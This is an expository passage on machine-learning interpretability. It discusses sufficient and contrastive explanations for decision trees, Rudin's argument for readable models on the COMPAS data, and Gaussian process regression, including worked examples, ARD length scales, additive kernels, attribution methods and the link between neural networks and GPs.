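The omission is more serious than the redundancy, because someone who reads rule 2 in isolation will make wrong predictions about other cases, while someone who reads a whole path in a tree will only remember more than necessary. The later a rule comes, the more conditions a reader has to keep in mind, so a list of 50 short rules can be much harder to understand than it looks.

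### Whether redundancy matters

Marques-Silva concedes that a redundant path is still correct, but argues that if redundancy were acceptable, one could just as well report every feature as the explanation. This goes too far, because a path with four conditions, one of them redundant, is far easier to use than a list of 50 features. His better argument is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so redundant conditions may push an explanation past that limit. The experiments by Lage and colleagues only partly support this, since complicated rules mainly slowed people down.

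Redundancy matters more to someone who wants to contest a decision, but removing it may not show them what would change the outcome. Suppose a court's records wrongly give a 20-year-old with two prior offences a juvenile record. The sufficient reason in the table is his age and that record, so he might try to have the record corrected. The prediction would stay the same, because his age and two offences are also enough for the tree to predict rearrest. He needs a *contrastive explanation*, a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the prediction to change. One such set contains only his age, and another contains both the juvenile record and the number of offences. Izza and colleagues show that for a tree, a computer can find all of these sets in polynomial time as well.

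Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. The condition matters because a person can understand a tree whose paths are longer than necessary. They also say that trees deserve their reputation because a computer can quickly find exact explanations for them. The same task is still hard to carry out at scale for neural networks. On this view, trees have a real advantage, but people need software to get the full benefit.

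### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument doesn't depend on explanations being as short as possible.

She first argues that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful. If an explanation always agreed with a black box, people could use it instead of the black box. So the explanation must disagree in some cases, and one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

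This is a good argument against using a simple model to imitate a complicated one, but it doesn't rule out exact explanations of single predictions. A sufficient reason, for example, is an exact explanation that a separate method can compute after training, so it is both post-hoc and faithful.

In practice, the feature values that popular post-hoc methods give as explanations are often not sufficient to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva reports tests of Anchors, a method that looks for a few feature values that guarantee a model's prediction. The tests used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and a logic-based program checked whether the reported values were sufficient. 84.4% of the explanations failed on the COMPAS data and 99.7% failed on a German credit dataset, but only 3.0% failed on a set of loan data.

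The test was strict because it counted every combination of feature values as possible, including some that would never occur, and an explanation failed if it had a single exception, although Anchors only aims for rules that hold with high probability. Later tests that excluded some unrealistic combinations gave better results on average. Even so, a person who takes such an explanation literally will often be wrong. Marques-Silva calls the interpretability of simple models a myth, but these results support Rudin's premise.

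Her next premise is that readable models often match black boxes on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful name for each column. This contradicts the familiar diagram in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. Her best-known example is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years, fitted to the COMPAS data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
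2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The COMPAS data record a commercial risk score of the same name, which uses a questionnaire of more than 100 questions and a secret formula. Rudin reports that the rule list is about as accurate as the score. CORELS, the program that found the list, can prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a better balance of accuracy and length.

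A defendant can check this list against his own record and easily spot a wrong age or a miscounted offence. In a long questionnaire with a secret formula, such an error may go unnoticed. The list also exposes features that people may want to dispute. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences, but the prediction changes to no arrest on his 21st birthday. It predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with the same record.

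The list is less informative about what leads to arrest. The tree that Izza and colleagues examined comes from the same data and is about as accurate, with about two-thirds of its predictions correct. Yet the tree uses juvenile record and ignores sex, while the list does the opposite. Someone who saw only one of them might conclude that the features it leaves out don't matter. Additive models of these data differed similarly on race.

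Rudin concludes from her two premises that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. One of her proposals, narrower than her paper's title suggests, is that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This is hard to object to on grounds of accuracy, because it applies only when choosing the interpretable model would not reduce accuracy.

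Rudin's conclusion depends on somebody benefiting from being able to read the model. The apartment experiments cast doubt on this for lay people, but the asthma case supports it for experts. The conclusion is therefore strongest where someone with relevant knowledge has time to study the model before anyone relies on it.

### When a simple accurate model exists

Her proposal also requires knowing whether an equally accurate readable model exists. Finding the smallest accurate tree is NP-hard, so a search may fail even when such a model exists.

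Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr looked for a way to tell in advance. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), they studied the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of some class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They measure its size with the Rashomon ratio:

Rashomon ratio = volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the whole class

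If a large share of the models in a class are accurate, a readable one is more likely to be among them. Suppose that 1% of the models in a class are accurate and 500 models are simple enough to read. If those 500 were a random sample of the class, the probability that none of them was accurate would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Simple models aren't a random sample of all models, so for a task that depends on fine detail, all 500 simple ones might be bad even though many complicated models are good. Semenova and her co-authors therefore need further assumptions for their proofs, for instance that every complicated model has a simple one close to it.

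Measuring the ratio is difficult too, so they suggest an easier check, which is to train several very different kinds of model on the same data. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. Similar performance doesn't prove this, because models may also perform alike when the outcome is hard to predict from the available features, which is a plausible reading of the COMPAS results. The simple model is still preferable in that case, since the complicated one is harder to understand and no more accurate, but such a result is weak evidence about tasks on which much higher accuracy is possible.

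### Readable rules over unreadable inputs

Deep networks usually perform far better than trees or linear models on photographs and most language tasks. Rudin's second premise, as it applies to trees and rule lists, therefore mostly concerns tabular data. For images, she favours networks with parts that people can inspect.

Owen Shen's digit-recognition trees show why making a model simple isn't enough. The tree that used the 784 pixel values of each image directly was right about 50% of the time with only three questions. That is respectable for a tree with at most eight leaves, which can predict at most eight of the ten digits.

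A person can work out the tree's prediction for any image by looking up three pixels and comparing each one's brightness with a threshold, so the tree is fully simulatable. A sufficient reason for any of its predictions contains at most three pixel values. But knowing that one pixel was darker than a threshold doesn't explain what makes an image a 4.

Shen's other tree used features that people can name. It first checked whether the digit was less than 7.5 pixels wide and, if so, predicted a 1. That is easy to understand, as is its use of corners to tell a 4 from a 7. However, this tree needed ten levels to match the accuracy of the three-level pixel tree, whose questions were obscure.

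Text falls between tables and photographs in how well simple rules work on it. Single words are readable, and a few rules about them may be enough to catch much of the spam in an inbox. Translating and summarising depend on how words relate across whole passages, and no short list of rules about single words does either nearly as well as a language model.

### Understanding a model that nobody discloses

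A readable model helps only the people who are allowed to read it. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS may be fairly simple inside, but outsiders can't check because its owner keeps it secret. Conversely, a company may publish all the weights of a language model, and people may still be unable to understand how it works.

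Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to give lenders a way to use readable models without disclosing them. Unlike Lipton, they use "transparent" to mean open to outsiders. They worry that a competitor could submit many invented loan applications, collect the answers and train a copy of the model. Faithful explanations would speed this up, because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of applicants. They fear that without such protection, lenders will keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations.

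The Faithful Defense method works on sets of if-then rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old refused under this rule might be given the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true, since everyone who meets both conditions is refused, but it hides the fact that the rule also applies to older people. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible, within a limit on its length.

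Zhong and colleagues deliberately add the kind of redundancy that Izza and colleagues remove. They count the longer explanation as completely faithful because the lender could have split the original rule into one for people up to 20 and another for everyone older. The split version would make the same decisions, and age would be part of the rule.

That defence is logically sound, but it shows how little faithfulness guarantees. The lender's staff and any auditor with access to the rules can understand the model completely. The applicant has a true statement, but she may still conclude from it that her age counted against her, or that she should apply again when she is 21. If her income hasn't changed by then, she would be refused again.

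## Gaussian process regression

Training a tree or a rule list condenses the data into a few readable statements. A Gaussian process (GP) instead keeps every training example and uses all of them in every prediction. Even so, Seitz writes in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models* (2022) that GPs are already more transparent than neural networks. This reputation comes mostly from their exact mathematics and from the assumptions users have to state in advance.

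### From a kernel to a prediction

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data come in, this distribution is called the prior. It has a mean, which people usually set to zero after subtracting the average from the outputs, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

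k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The signal variance s² determines how far the function typically deviates from its mean. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly outputs become unrelated as their inputs move apart. The correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when their inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and about 0.01 at three.

Measured outputs also contain noise, with variance σ². Under the prior, the measured outputs and the unknown value at a new input have a joint Gaussian distribution. To predict, we fix the measured outputs at the values that actually occurred and work out which distribution remains for the unknown value. The result is again Gaussian, with

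mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the training outputs, and K is a table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. The list k* contains the kernel values between the new input x* and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. In *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of feature selection with GPs, Cai (2026) notes that GP regression needs only these two formulas to make a prediction.

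The claim that GPs are transparent is based mostly on the formulas. They are exact for a given kernel, so there is no risk of stopping training too early. The kernel specifies the assumptions about the function, and every prediction comes with a variance, which gives an error bar. The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights (K + σ²I)⁻¹k*, so a person can in principle see how each training case contributed to the prediction.

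### A prediction from two measurements

Suppose the training data are an output of 1 at input 0 and an output of 2 at input 1. The kernel's variance and length scale are both 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and we want to predict the output at input 2.

The kernel value is 0.1353 between inputs 2 and 0, and 0.6065 between inputs 2 and 1. It is also 0.6065 between the two training inputs. Inverting the two-by-two matrix gives

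weight on the first output = (1.1 × 0.1353 − 0.6065 × 0.6065) / (1.1² − 0.6065²) = −0.260

weight on the second output = (1.1 × 0.6065 − 0.6065 × 0.1353) / (1.1² − 0.6065²) = 0.695

The predicted mean is −0.260 × 1 + 0.695 × 2, or 1.13.

The negative weight is surprising because the kernel gives inputs 0 and 2 a positive covariance. If the first output had been 2 instead of 1, the prediction would have fallen to 0.87. The calculation of the weight starts from the direct link between inputs 0 and 2 and subtracts the link through input 1. Once we know the output at input 1, the output at input 0 mainly provides information about the trend. A higher value at input 0 means the function was rising less steeply, so it is likely to be lower at input 2. The first output thus works much like a suppressor variable, mainly adjusting what the other measurement implies.

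Someone might also ask how much the first measurement contributed to the 1.13. There are at least three exact answers. In the weighted sum, its contribution is −0.260. We can also write the same mean as a sum of bell-shaped curves, one centred on each training input:

mean(x) = −0.134 × k(x, 0) + 1.892 × k(x, 1)

At input 2, the curve for the first measurement contributes only −0.018 to the prediction. But if we delete the measurement and recalculate, the prediction is 1.10, so including it raised the prediction by 0.03.

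These answers are consistent because the weight gives the effect of changing the measured value, while deletion gives the effect of not having the measurement. From the second measurement alone, the GP would have predicted 1.10 at input 0. The actual value there was slightly lower, and because its weight is negative, this raised the prediction. All of this is visible in the formulas, but a person who reads only the weight of −0.260 would probably conclude that the first measurement lowered the prediction.

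The length scale makes a larger difference than either measurement's exact value. The table repeats the calculation with a length scale of 3.

| | Length scale 1 | Length scale 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first output | −0.260 | −0.045 |
| Weight on the second output | 0.695 | 0.898 |
| Predicted mean at input 2 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With the longer length scale, the function changes slowly, so its value at input 2 should be close to its value at input 1. With the shorter length scale, the prediction at input 2 is already returning to the prior mean of zero. At input 10, the prediction would be almost exactly zero with a standard deviation of 1, as if there were no data.

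People usually choose the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the GP assigns to the observed outputs. With n training outputs, its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the kernel fits the data well. The second penalises flexibility, because a flexible kernel spreads its probability over many possible datasets, leaving less for the observed one. For the two measurements, the total is −3.58 with a length scale of 1 and −3.98 with a length scale of 3. The data are therefore 1.5 times as probable under the shorter length scale, which is weak evidence for a choice that changes the prediction by 0.62 and the standard deviation by almost half.

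### How transparent a GP is

A GP with two training points is simulatable, since a person with a calculator can reproduce its predictions. With 5,000 points, the table K has 25 million entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 5,000³, or 125 billion, operations. A computer does this once, but every later prediction is still a sum of 5,000 terms. The rent formula has three parameters whether it is fitted to 300 flats or 300,000, but simulating a GP by hand takes more numbers and more arithmetic as the training set grows.

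A reader could look only at the ten training cases with the largest weights. That may be enough when the length scale is short and few cases are nearby. When the length scale is long, many cases have similar kernel values, and large positive and negative weights can cancel, so those ten cases may give a poor idea of the total.

One way to shorten the list is to replace the training points with a small number of artificial ones, called inducing points, that summarise them. Seitz reports that after training these points often look like prototypes. In a 2017 model for images, they were recognisable patches of the objects in each class. People can look at the inducing points, but the predictions are no longer exact. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, count such approximations as a loss of algorithmic transparency.

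A GP does better on decomposability. Its length scale, signal variance and noise variance each have a meaning a person can state. The reason for choosing a particular kernel may still be unclear. Roscher and colleagues call the choice between a linear and a nonlinear kernel typically transparent, but they say using the common Gaussian kernel "can be a non-transparent design decision". With several features, this kernel depends on the straight-line distance between two cases. For flats, that means adding squared differences in floor area to squared differences in distance from the centre, and few people could say why two flats should count as similar when that sum is small. Roscher and colleagues recommend distance measures based on knowledge of the subject.

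They also call the fitted GP itself transparent, because it is a sum of kernel functions. But by their definition a neural network is transparent as a model too, since people can write down its structure mathematically. Meeting this standard is therefore weak evidence that people can understand either model.

Apart from the choice of kernel, algorithmic transparency is the GP's strongest point. For a fixed kernel, two people with the same data get the same answer. Roscher and colleagues suggest that choosing the kernel's settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood makes a design decision part of the algorithm. According to Cai's survey, this only partly solves the problem, because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks and people who start the search from different values may end up with different length scales. Cai recommends running the search from several starting values, and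 being more cautious if the results vary widely. A linear model fitted by least squares doesn't need this search or these precautions.

### Length scales as a measure of relevance

When there are several features, people usually give each its own length scale:

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² / ℓⱼ²)

If ℓⱼ is very large, differences in feature j hardly affect the kernel, and the prediction is nearly flat along that feature. People therefore read 1/ℓⱼ as the feature's relevance, a method called *automatic relevance determination* (ARD). According to Cai, David MacKay devised it for neural networks in the early 1990s, and an entry using it won an energy-use prediction contest with about 150 entrants.

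Maximizing the marginal likelihood tends to give irrelevant features long length scales, which leaves them little influence on the predictions. A short length scale would add flexibility, which is penalized, without improving the fit. Cai demonstrates this with 120 data points and two features, only one of which affects the output. The relevant feature received a length scale of about 1.7 and the other about 140. Cai lists interpretability among ARD's advantages because one can rank the features by 1/ℓⱼ.

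But a length scale measures how quickly the output varies along a feature, not how much the feature matters. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, tested this on artificial data with eight features. The output was a sum of eight sine curves, one per feature, plus noise. Some curves were almost straight over the range of the data, while others completed a full wave. The researchers scaled every curve to a variance of 1, so all eight features were equally relevant.

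They generated 200 datasets of 300 points each and fitted a GP with ARD to each one. On average, ARD gave features with nearly straight curves far lower relevance values than those with wavy ones. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test and found that ARD gave half of the features relevance values close to zero. Discarding those features would have removed half of the signal.

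A weight in a linear model measures steepness, while an inverse length scale measures something closer to waviness. An input whose effect is a steep straight line can therefore have a long length scale and appear irrelevant. A length scale also doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. The rent formula's weight of −30 per kilometre shows that rents fall with distance from the centre and how steeply, but a length scale of three kilometres shows neither.

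Paananen and colleagues proposed two measures based on predictions. One moves each training case slightly along a feature and records how much the predictive distribution changes. The other varies the feature over values that are plausible given the case's other features and calculates how much the predicted mean varies. When the features had bell-shaped distributions, both measures gave all eight features almost equal scores. When the features were spread evenly over a range, those with wavy curves still scored higher on both measures, but by a smaller margin than under ARD. Piironen and Vehtari had earlier measured how much the predictions changed when they left out one feature at a time, and found that all eight mattered equally. All three methods are post-hoc, and probing the fitted GP with them gave a better answer than reading its parameters.

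Both groups say they are criticising the interpretation and not the kernel, because separate length scales often improve predictions. The experiments used artificial data with additive effects, where relevance is easy to define, but they still clearly show that 1/ℓⱼ is not a general measure of importance. Cai accepts this result.

Cai's survey describes further problems with the ranking. With some common kernels, even unlimited measurements within a fixed region can determine only a ratio of signal variance to length scale, so two fits may make nearly the same predictions with visibly different length scales. ARD also never gives a relevance of exactly zero, so people have to choose a cutoff for relevance. A sensible way to choose it is to add an invented feature known to be irrelevant and see what score it gets.

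Relevant features become harder to identify as the total number of features grows. Cai mixed three relevant features with increasing numbers of irrelevant ones, using 150 data points. At 40 features, the two strongest still stood out, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. Other researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, a GP with an explicit on-off switch for each feature finds the relevant ones as data accumulate, but no general proof of this kind exists for ARD.

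### Additive kernels

Another way to make a GP readable is to restrict its kernel. If the kernel is a sum of two kernels, k₁ for floor area and k₂ for distance from the centre, the predicted mean splits exactly:

mean = k₁*ᵀα + k₂*ᵀα, where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The first term depends only on floor area and the second only on distance. People can plot each as a curve, as in a GAM, and the GP adds an error band. The reader can then understand the curve without considering the thousands of training points that produced it.

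Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen extended this idea in *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) by adding products of one-feature kernels. For instance, k₁ × k₂ represents an interaction between floor area and distance. Ten features give 1,024 possible terms, from a constant up to an interaction of all ten. The method calculates their sum without listing them, and gives all terms of the same order a shared variance. The fitted variances show whether the data are best modeled with single features, pairs or larger interactions.

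Such a sum isn't automatically easy to interpret, because many sets of curves produce the same total. Adding 100 to the curve for floor area and subtracting 100 from the one for distance changes nothing, and an interaction term can absorb part of a single-feature curve. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman addressed this in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) with a constraint that other researchers had proposed earlier. Each term must average zero over the data distribution, and no term may overlap with another. Durrande and colleagues achieved this by replacing each one-feature kernel kᵢ with

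k̃ᵢ(x, x′) = kᵢ(x, x′) − E[kᵢ(x, S)] × E[kᵢ(x′, S)] / E[kᵢ(S, T)]

where S and T are independent random values of the feature and E is the average over them. The subtraction removes the constant part of each curve, so no curve can trade a constant with another.

Lu and her co-authors could set the high-order terms to zero on all the datasets they considered, which suggests that a few curves and simple interactions are often enough. But the construction treats one feature at a time, so it can only guarantee that the terms don't overlap when the features are independent. If large flats tend to be far from the centre, there can still be more than one way to divide an effect between the curves for area and distance. As in any additive model, the curves can also contain suppressors.

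Seitz objects that an additive structure is too restrictive for complex data such as images and will typically predict them less well. He is probably right about images, because a single pixel means little on its own. For tables with meaningful columns, the results of Lu and her co-authors are better evidence than his general objection.

### Kernels described in words

The kernel can also be readable. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud et al., 2013) builds kernels from a few simple ones, such as those for smooth, linear and periodic functions. Adding two kernels describes a sum of two patterns. Multiplying them combines their properties, so a periodic kernel times a linear one describes a seasonal pattern whose swings grow over time.

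*Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior* (2020) summarises how a computer searches for a suitable combination of kernels. The program fits a set of candidate kernels by maximising their likelihood, keeps the best, extends it with further sums and products, and fits the new candidates. In the 2013 work, the resulting kernels split a signal into parts that people could check, and often extrapolated time series accurately.

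*Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014) added automatic reports that explain each part of the result in plain language and plot it. The system, which became known as the Automatic Statistician, rewrites the kernel as a sum of products and translates each product into a phrase. For example, it might describe a monthly sales series as a steady rise, a yearly cycle and short-term variation, each with its own plot. Kim and Teh (2017), in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, report that the output is 10 to 15 pages long. They also made the search faster, so that its running time grows with the square of the number of data points rather than the cube.

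*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) describes these reports as correct by construction, because every simple kernel and every operation has a fixed sentence template. The report therefore can't misdescribe the kernel, which is an advantage over using a separate program to write plausible explanations for a network, as in Lipton's example of the game-playing system.

The same 2026 work shows that descriptions of kernels become less reliable outside the fixed grammar. An automated agent invents new kernels and registers a description of each one before tuning. The description states what the agent intended, but the tuned kernel may behave differently. For one kernel, the agent expected periodic patterns at several scales, which the tuned kernel did not use. In a kernel built from a bank of sine waves, tuning settled on frequencies between 0.021 and 0.143 cycles over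 the whole record. Even the fastest wave completed only about a seventh of a cycle, so the bank modelled slow curvature. Calling the kernel periodic would have been misleading about the fit, even though its formula was periodic. The final reports therefore include the results of tuning, and the researchers had them checked against the finished program.

An accurate description of the kernel may still be wrong about what was measured. If a laboratory recalibrates its instrument every January, the measurements may contain a yearly cycle that the measured quantity doesn't have. The search can also stop at one of several kernel combinations that fit about equally well, much as different GAM methods produced different curves for the same data.

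### Attribution methods for GPs

Researchers have developed several post-hoc explanations of GPs because people can't learn everything they want to know from kernels and length scales. Seitz wanted explanations for individual images. ARD gives each pixel the same relevance score in every image, but the important pixels depend on where the object is.

Seitz's method uses the fact that the derivative of a GP is also a GP if the kernel is smooth enough. It therefore gives the slope of the prediction along each feature with an error bar, whereas the usual gradient methods for neural networks give only a single number. Classification requires an approximation.

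For the two measurements from earlier, a length scale of 1 gives a slope of −1.11 at input 2, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Even the sign of the slope is therefore uncertain, which a saliency map wouldn't show. A length scale of 3 gives a slope of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The explanation depends on the kernel as much as the prediction does, and its error bar doesn't include uncertainty about which kernel to use.

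Seitz considers two ways to turn slopes into scores. One multiplies the slope by the feature's value. The other, called integrated gradients, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance between them. With a length scale of 1 and a baseline of zero, the first method gives the example's only feature a score of −2.22. The second gives it 0.12, which is the prediction at input 2 minus the prediction at input 0. Both calculations are exact, so knowing the GP perfectly doesn't tell us which score to use.

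*Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) applies Shapley values to GPs. Because a GP's prediction is a random variable, each feature's share of it is too. The paper's method, GP-SHAP, computes the mean and variance of each share and the covariances between shares. For a predicted rent, it might attribute €60 ± 50 to the flat's size and €40 ± 5 to its location. Size has the larger mean, but its share is so uncertain that location may matter more.

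GP-SHAP uses observational Shapley values, so it can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. It also has to consider every subset of the features or take a sample of them. With 20 features, there are more than a million subsets. Chau and colleagues offer a second version that includes the uncertainty from sampling.

Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, avoid this computational burden by using additive GPs with the constraint that keeps their terms separate. They define the value of a set of features as the sum of all the terms that involve only those features. The Shapley value of a feature is its own term, plus half of each pair term it appears in, a third of each three-way term, and so on. If floor area adds €90 to a rent, distance subtracts €40 and their interaction adds €20, the Shapley values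 are €100 for area and −€30 for distance. The method computes these values exactly, in time that grows with the square of the number of features.

They explain why even a GP designed to be interpretable needs a summary. The number of possible interactions doubles with each added feature, and they compare reading all of them to examining every tree in a random forest. They also argue that a GAM may be readable to a machine learning specialist but opaque to a doctor. Their summary shortens the result but hides part of it, because a person who sees only €100 and −€30 can't tell that €20 came from the interaction.

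The existence of these methods is weak evidence that GPs are opaque, since Chau and colleagues cite similar tools for linear models and trees, models that almost everyone considers more readable. The reasons people give for developing them are more informative. A kernel describes the functions that the GP considers likely, and a length scale describes one feature across all cases, but neither explains an individual prediction. In an ordinary GP, the features also enter the kernel together, so no feature has a separate term that a person could read.

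Seitz, Chau and Mohammadi and their colleagues could calculate distributions over explanations because the GP has exact formulas for its means and covariances. This advantage depends on the type of GP. A deep GP stacks GPs in layers. Liu, Ajirak and Djurić (2023) found these hidden layers hard to interpret, which is partly why they built the tree-like model in *Gaussian Process-Gated Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*.

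### How uncertain a prediction is, and why it was made

People easily mistake a GP's error bar, its most distinctive feature, for an explanation. The formula for the variance doesn't contain the training outputs. If the outputs in the example had been 1 and 200 instead of 1 and 2, the standard deviation at input 2 would still be 0.78 for the same kernel. The outputs affect the error bar only when people use them to choose the kernel's settings. For a given kernel and noise variance, the error bar therefore depends on how close the new case is to the training cases, and doesn't explain why the prediction is high or low.

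On Lipton's account, trusting a model requires knowing which cases it is likely to get wrong, and a wide error bar from a Gaussian process (GP) identifies some of them. If a GP predicts that a patient will recover in 12 days, plus or minus six, a doctor has a reason to rely on it less than if the margin were one day. But the doctor can't tell from the error bar whether the prediction reflects the patient's age, blood pressure or something else.

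A prediction made for a bad reason can also have a narrow error bar. Trained on enough of the pneumonia records, a GP would give people with asthma a low predicted risk with a narrow error bar, even though their risk was low because of the extra care they received. More data of the same kind would narrow the error bar further. Reading the asthma rule exposed the problem, which no measure of uncertainty would have done.

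The error bar also doesn't include uncertainty about the kernel. In the example, the standard deviation was 0.78 with one length scale and 0.43 with the other, although the data barely favoured either. If we give both length scales equal prior probability and weight their predictions by how well each explains the data, the prediction becomes 1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.73. Cai describes sampling methods that do this for all possible length scales, but they need hundreds or thousands of repetitions, so people often use a single best value. Cai calls GP error bars calibrated, meaning that they match how often predictions miss by a given amount, but this is only safe to assume if the kernel suits the data.

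Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, calculate how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction. Chau and colleagues prove that this contribution differs from the uncertainty of an explanation. Suppose a flat is unusually large but in a familiar location. Its size may account for most of the uncertainty in its predicted rent, because the training data contain few flats that large, while its location accounts for most of the predicted rent itself. A tenant who wants to challenge the rent needs to know about the location, while a surveyor deciding which flats to measure next needs to know about the size.

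## Gaussian processes that match neural networks

In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a GP as the layer gets wider, and others later extended the result to deep networks. If GPs are transparent and some deep networks are GPs, it seems to follow that those networks are transparent too.

### The infinite-width limit

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of the values of its N hidden units:

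output(x) = b + w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_N h_N(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is the value of unit j for input x, after its nonlinear function. Before training, all the weights are independent random draws with mean zero. The output weights have variance s_w²/N, which keeps the output from growing with the number of units, and b has variance s_b².

For any one input, the output is then a sum of many small, independent terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a bell-shaped distribution as N grows. The same holds for several inputs together, so the outputs at any ten inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is, by definition, a GP. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

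k(x, x′) = s_b² + s_w² × E[h(x) h(x′)]

where E is the average over the random weights of a hidden unit. The outputs at two inputs vary together if the inputs tend to activate the same units.

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks one layer at a time. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the sums entering the next layer's units follow a GP, so the central limit theorem applies again. Alexander Matthews and colleagues (2018) treated the case where all the layers widen at once.

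The most common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For a layer of ReLU units the kernel is

k(x, x′) = s_b² + (s_w² / 2π) × √(k₀(x, x) × k₀(x′, x′)) × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where k₀ is the kernel of the layer below and θ is the angle whose cosine is k₀(x, x′) / √(k₀(x, x) × k₀(x′, x′)). For the first layer, k₀(x, x′) is s_b² + s_w² × (x·x′)/d, where d is the number of inputs.

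If s_b is zero, θ is the angle between the two inputs, drawn as arrows from the origin. The correlation between their outputs is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0.32 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the kernels of deeper networks. For inputs at right angles, the correlation rises to 0.49 with two hidden layers and 0.87 with ten, so a very deep network of this kind treats nearly all inputs alike.

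This GP describes the network before training. Conditioning it on data gives the predictions of Bayesian training, which weights every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. People normally train networks by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. A related kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes training by gradient descent. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) notes that as the network's width goes to infinity, this kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

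### The argument from equivalence

The puzzle can now be put as an argument:

1. GPs are transparent.
2. Some infinitely wide deep networks are GPs.
3. So those networks are transparent.

Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but people can run the equivalent GP, and it performs much like networks of ordinary size. Lee and colleagues trained both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best ReLU network classified 53.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 55.7% for the best GP with a ReLU kernel. On handwritten digits, the network scored 98.6% and the GP 98.8%.

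Another reply is that transparency is a property of how a function is written, not of the function itself. The decision trees that DeepRED extracts from a network compute nearly the same function as the network, but that doesn't make the network's weights readable. This reply blocks the inference, but an obvious response is to read the GP instead of the weights.

The first premise is true in only one of Lipton's three senses of transparency. It holds for algorithmic transparency, because the data determine a single answer once someone has chosen the depth, the nonlinear function and the two variances.

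Simulatability doesn't carry over, because each prediction is a sum of 45,000 terms, one for each training image.

Decomposability mostly fails too. The ReLU kernel is an explicit formula, but it compares two photographs by the angle between their lists of pixel values. Moving a horse slightly to the left can change that angle considerably, while the angle between photographs of a horse and a cow in the same meadow may be small. As with the Gaussian kernel, it is hard to say why this measure should count as similarity.

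The formula is easier to judge when the inputs have meanings. For example, a network might predict a flat's rent from its size and its distance from the centre. If one flat is 50 square metres and four kilometres out, and another is 100 square metres and eight kilometres out, their arrows point the same way. If s_b is zero, the correlation is then exactly 1, and the network must predict twice the rent for the second flat, whatever the training data contain. A landlord could recognise this as a bad assumption, but would be much less likely to notice it from the network's weights.

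### What theorems an exact kernel allows

The better argument for the equivalence is that it lets people prove things about networks. If the true function is a random draw from the GP, the expected squared error of the prediction at a new input equals the GP's posterior variance there. Anyone can calculate this variance before seeing the training outputs, so the result is a theorem about how well the model will generalise.

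Real photographs don't meet the assumption, but the variance is still informative. Lee and colleagues sorted test images by the GP's predicted error, averaged the results in groups of 100, and found that predicted error correlated strongly with actual error.

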